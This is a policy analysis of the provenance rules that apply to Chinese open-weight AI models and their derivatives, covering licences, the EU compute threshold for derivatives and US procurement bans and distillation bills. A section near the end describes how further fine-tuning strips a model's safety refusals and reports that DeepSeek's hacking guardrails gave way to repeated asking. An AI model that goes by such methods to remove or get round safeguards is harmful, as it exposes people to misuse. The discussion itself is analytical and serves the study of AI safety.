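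The gap in computing could shrink if Chinese companies rent or smuggle more chips, or if China makes better ones. It could also grow, because American companies are building much larger data centres and can use their best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

A breakthrough would also have to stay secret long enough to matter, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, and American companies can use those methods with far more chips.

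## Rules that depend on where a model came from

The US Defense Department may not use AI "developed by" DeepSeek. This rule is easy to apply to DeepSeek's own models but harder to apply to Rakuten AI 3.0, which a Japanese company almost certainly made by training DeepSeek's weights further. Licences, European guidelines and American bills use different tests to decide whose model a derivative is, so the same model can count as new under one rule and as borrowed under another.

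### What licences require of a derivative

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, requires only that copies and changed versions keep its notice. Under Apache 2.0, which Rakuten chose, a developer who distributes a derivative must include the licence, mark changed files, and keep existing credits, including any in a NOTICE file. Apache 2.0 also grants users rights to the contributors' relevant patents.

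Neither licence requires a company to name the base model in its advertising, publish its own weights or offer its version on the same terms. The conditions of both licences apply to copies of the model, so a company that keeps a derivative on its own servers and gives users only the answers usually doesn't have to include a notice. Rakuten had to credit DeepSeek because it published the weights. If it had kept them private and used a version of V3 under the MIT licence, it could have left DeepSeek uncredited without breaking the terms.

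Moonshot closed this gap for large companies. Its licence for Kimi K2.5 is the MIT licence plus a requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. The requirement also applies to derivatives, even if the company never publishes them. Cursor's commercial partnership with Moonshot may have had different terms.

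Moonshot went further with Kimi K3. Kan and colleagues report that any "model as a service" business making more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement before serving the model. The condition mainly affects cloud companies that could otherwise undercut Moonshot's prices for K3. A hospital that ran K3 for its staff would presumably not need an agreement, but it might have fewer hosts to choose from.

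Some contracts also treat distilled models as derivatives. DeepSeek's 2023 licence agreement, which covered the original V3, counted a model as a derivative if its developer trained it on V3's output to make it perform similarly, even if it contained none of V3's weights. Developers of derivatives had to pass on DeepSeek's restrictions on use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have a similar aim.

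Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who never agreed to them. A developer who finds a chatbot's answers on a public web page has no contract with the company that made the chatbot. It is also uncertain how far copyright protects weights, because software, not a person, produces them. If copyright does not apply, even an ordinary licence may bind only those who accepted it.

### The European Union's one-third threshold

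The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, among other things, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines under which a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses a third as much computing as training the original did. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it has to document its own training but not the original developer's.

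Suppose a government commissions a national model built on DeepSeek-V3 and offers it in the EU. Pre-training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The table applies the six-operations rule to different amounts of further training.

| New training text | Operations | Share of V3's pre-training | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | No |
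| 1 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²³ | 6.8% | No |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 34% | Yes |

The chip time needed to cross the threshold would cost about $1.8 million at $2 an hour and the speed DeepSeek reached, which the government could easily afford. Finding enough text would be harder, because it would take about 4.9 trillion tokens, 33 times the dataset for Kazakhstan's KazLLM. Most national models that start from a large foreign base will therefore stay below the threshold. If Cursor's figures are right, its Composer 2 is well above the threshold, because Cursor added three times as much computing as went into the base model.

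If the modifying company can neither learn nor estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines let it take a third of a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the figure is 10²³ operations, a third of which is 3.3 × 10²². For a model that the Act classes as a systemic risk, it is 10²⁵, a third of which is 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Which limit applies can determine whether a company counts as a new provider in the EU. The Arabic training of humain-m3 took roughly 1.4 × 10²³ operations, probably between 3 and 10 per cent of what MiniMax used for the original. On that estimate, HUMAIN would not become a new provider. If HUMAIN had no basis for an estimate and the lower fixed figure applied, the same training would be about four times the limit.

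The Commission's threshold determines who must document a model. It was not designed to measure dependence on a foreign supplier and would do so poorly. A company that trained V3 on five trillion new tokens would be a provider under EU law but would still have needed DeepSeek's weights. At the other extreme, South Korea's contest excluded Naver for borrowing two encoders.

### American bans and bills in December 2026

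Congress has so far enacted only narrow bans. The most important is section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also covers successor models and AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. The ban extends to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use this AI on the department's contracts. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work.

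Section 1532 is much weaker on other Chinese developers. It requires the Secretary only to "consider" excluding their AI if it poses a risk to national security. Alibaba clearly falls into this group, since it is based in China and is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But section 1532 does not by itself stop a defence contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as banning systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, which is broader than the statute's wording. According to the same summary, section 6604 orders guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek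 out of civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would revise the ban. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists section 1651 as "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence". The next section concerns an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product. The Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June, but in July the Senate fell short of the votes needed to open debate (Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*). The House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

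Negotiators from both chambers were still preparing a final text in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to include three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. One would stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Neither chamber had voted on the final package, so section 1651 was not yet law.

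The No Adversarial AI Act, a broader procurement ban that has been before Congress since June 2025, would cover all federal executive agencies, not just the Defense Department. According to Profit's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025), a federal council would keep a list of models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption. A model could come off the list if someone proved that no foreign adversary controlled it. The bill has sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* quotes one of them, John Moolenaar, as saying that China's Communist Party "steals, scales, and subverts".

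H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, deals with distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an opinion article in a student magazine, explains how it would work:

1. The Secretary of State would assess which companies had extracted abilities from American models without permission.
2. A government committee would vote on whether to add each company to the Commerce Department's Entity List.
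3. American companies would need a licence to supply a listed company, which Hansen expects would oblige AI companies to block its access to their models.

The Commerce Department can add companies to the list without this bill, and the administration has threatened sanctions over distillation. But Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the department added Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. None of these is a Chinese model developer accused of distillation.

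Zhipu's record suggests that a listing has limited effect. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but the company later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Anthropic later accused it of collecting millions of Claude's answers. The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
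|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, 2026 defence act | DeepSeek and High Flyer in defence systems and contracts | Law |
| Section 6604, 2026 defence act | DeepSeek in intelligence systems | Law |
| Section 1651, Senate's 2027 defence bill | Changes to the defence ban | Final bill not passed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Listed models in federal agencies | Not enacted |
| H.R. 8283 | Companies that distil American models without permission | Not enacted |

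On 20 November, two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose standards for identifying a model's origin and an AI bill of materials. Yeni Şafak reports that none of the recommendations has become law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and the Democrats will then control both chambers.

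### Could a regulator prove where a model came from?

Section 1532 does not define "developed by", so officials first have to decide what it means. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is clearly covered, since DeepSeek did the last stage of training, although Meta did most of the pre-training. Rakuten AI 3.0 is the reverse case, because Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. A contractor could argue that Rakuten developed the model, while an official worried about hidden flaws in DeepSeek's weights would want to treat it as DeepSeek's. A provenance test could show where the weights came from, but not which reading of the law is right.

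Congress could fix this by banning any model that contains weights from a listed developer. Investigators could compare the two models' weights directly if both sets were public, but they would have much weaker evidence if the listed developer kept its weights private. A ban that covered every model trained on DeepSeek's answers would be almost impossible to apply, because those answers are on the open web and developers may have collected them without knowing.

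The No Adversarial AI Act avoids some of these problems by naming models on a list, but a derivative usually has a new name. Officials would have to decide whether humain-m3 was developed in China, where MiniMax is based, or in Saudi Arabia, where HUMAIN commissioned it. An American company that runs a modified Qwen on its own servers could also plausibly argue that the model should be removed from the list because no foreign adversary controls it, even though Alibaba trained most of it.

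To apply the EU threshold, regulators need the number of operations in both training runs, and most of those records belong to the developers. Resemblance between the two models is irrelevant. The six-operations rule only estimates the number of operations, and does so poorly for reinforcement learning.

H.R. 8283 depends on evidence of what a company did rather than what its model contains. The American company whose model supplied the answers has the account records, but it competes with the company it accuses. Officials would have to check that the accounts belonged to the Chinese developer, which is difficult when customers use false names and proxy networks. Independent experts could examine the logs in confidence, which would be a better safeguard than a vote based on the accuser's summary.

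Most of these rules would be easier to enforce if suppliers had to provide a bill of materials, a signed document naming each base model. Officials could check these documents by running provenance tests on a sample of products, instead of having to prove every model's origin from scratch. A company that lied could be penalized for the false statement, which is usually easier to prove than a model's full history. Suppliers can name only the base models they know about, so each company in the chain would have to pass the information on.

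### China's support for openness

The Chinese government promotes open models as a contribution to other countries' development. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since it began in 2018. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that he called AI an "international public good" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

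The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Xi also promised 5,000 new AI training opportunities for developing countries, according to *AI Under Heaven*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute newsletter by Alex Colville.

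Colville doubts that Xi committed China to open weights. Xi used the slogan "open source and openness", which dates from a 2017 policy document and covers almost any sharing of research or technology. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied the slogan to chip designs. Colville thinks the wording leaves room for the government to withhold the most advanced models, and he cites a Reuters report that the leadership has discussed restricting foreign access to some AI products.

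Alibaba's behaviour supports his caution. Two days after the speech, the company said Qwen3.8 would be open, but it later kept Qwen4-Max closed. Its reasons may have been purely commercial, but official enthusiasm for openness evidently did not oblige it to publish the weights of its best model.

Chinese officials are also attaching conditions to the open release of models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. Such rules could be useful if they required developers to record which base model they used. But the article argues that an organisation able to spread a resource can also ration it, and the rules could give Beijing a way to decide which models go abroad.

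### Whether safeguards survive further training

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a very small amount of further training removed most of a chatbot's refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened them somewhat, though unintentionally.

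Sakana used the same flexibility to remove political refusals from its DeepSeek-based chatbot. This helped its users, but other developers can also remove refusals that protect people.

Some safeguards are weak before anyone modifies the model. According to Colville's newsletter, the UK's AI Security Institute found that people could get round DeepSeek's guardrails on hacking simply by asking again. A company that serves a closed model can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do this only on its own service. Companies that build on open weights therefore need to repeat the safety tests after their own training, whatever the base model scored.

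### Restricting models, leaving them open or regulating their use

The national security case against Chinese models is strongest for sensitive government work. A model can have flaws that ordinary tests miss, and an agency with American alternatives has little reason to accept that risk. Andy Ogles, who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, warns much more broadly that Chinese models could become the default foundation of the world's digital economy, with censorship built in and safety guardrails removed, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

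The evidence for a general ban is thin. The House committees spent seven months examining the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer. Yeni Şafak reports that they did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. This doesn't prove the models are safe, because three companies are a small sample and a hidden flaw could go unnoticed. But the committees also found that American open-weight models did not match the Chinese ones on price and performance, so a ban would leave companies with worse open-weight options.

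A ban on freely available models would also be hard to carry out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the administration might worry about harming start-ups that depend on the models.

Open weights can be dangerous wherever they come from, because a developer cannot recall them after publication. The best open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. An American ban on using Chinese models would not stop a criminal elsewhere from downloading one, and a powerful American open-weight model would create the same danger. Because a model's nationality matters much less than what it can do, a government worried about hacking should test models before their release and ask other governments to do the same.

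Hansen defends restrictions on distillation as a way to gain time. She argues that if Chinese developers fell further behind, American companies could slow down and test their models more thoroughly. That benefit depends on the companies using the time for testing, which H.R. 8283 does not require. Lim and Wen report that President Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead and has dismissed warnings of extinction as a "hoax". Hansen accepts that distillers can open new accounts and that stopping them all may be impossible.

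A simpler reason to act against distillation that involves fraud is that companies should not be able to use thousands of false accounts to use a service whose terms they have refused to accept. A government can punish this fraud without claiming that distillation explains China's progress or banning a technique that American companies also use.

The main argument for leaving weights open is that closed models make users dependent on a few suppliers. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that GPT-5.6 and Astra were delayed. They expect access to the best closed models to become more restricted, and think Anthropic and OpenAI may eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable models. A foreign government or a hospital may be better off with a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off.

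Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a defence of open models that almost every important AI company except Anthropic signed. He argued that open weights would spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over the technology they use. Kan and colleagues point out that Nvidia also needs many companies to build AI, because otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI could become its only two real customers. Huang may still be right about control despite this commercial interest, but his argument doesn't resolve the concern that people can misuse open weights and nobody can recall them.

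Chan and Remler prefer rules on how organisations use models. The government could discourage its suppliers from using Chinese AI and publish what it learns about security risks, leaving other companies to decide for themselves. A bank or power company could face stricter requirements than a shop with a chatbot, and a regulator could test the finished product, including any filters and the effects of further training. These rules would also apply to flawed American models.

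Regulating use is limited because a criminal running a model on private machines will not submit it for testing. It works best for organisations that a regulator can inspect, and these are also the organisations whose mistakes could affect a hospital, a power grid or a government office. Knowing the base model would help testers, and Congress could require suppliers to name it without first agreeing on which countries' models to ban.
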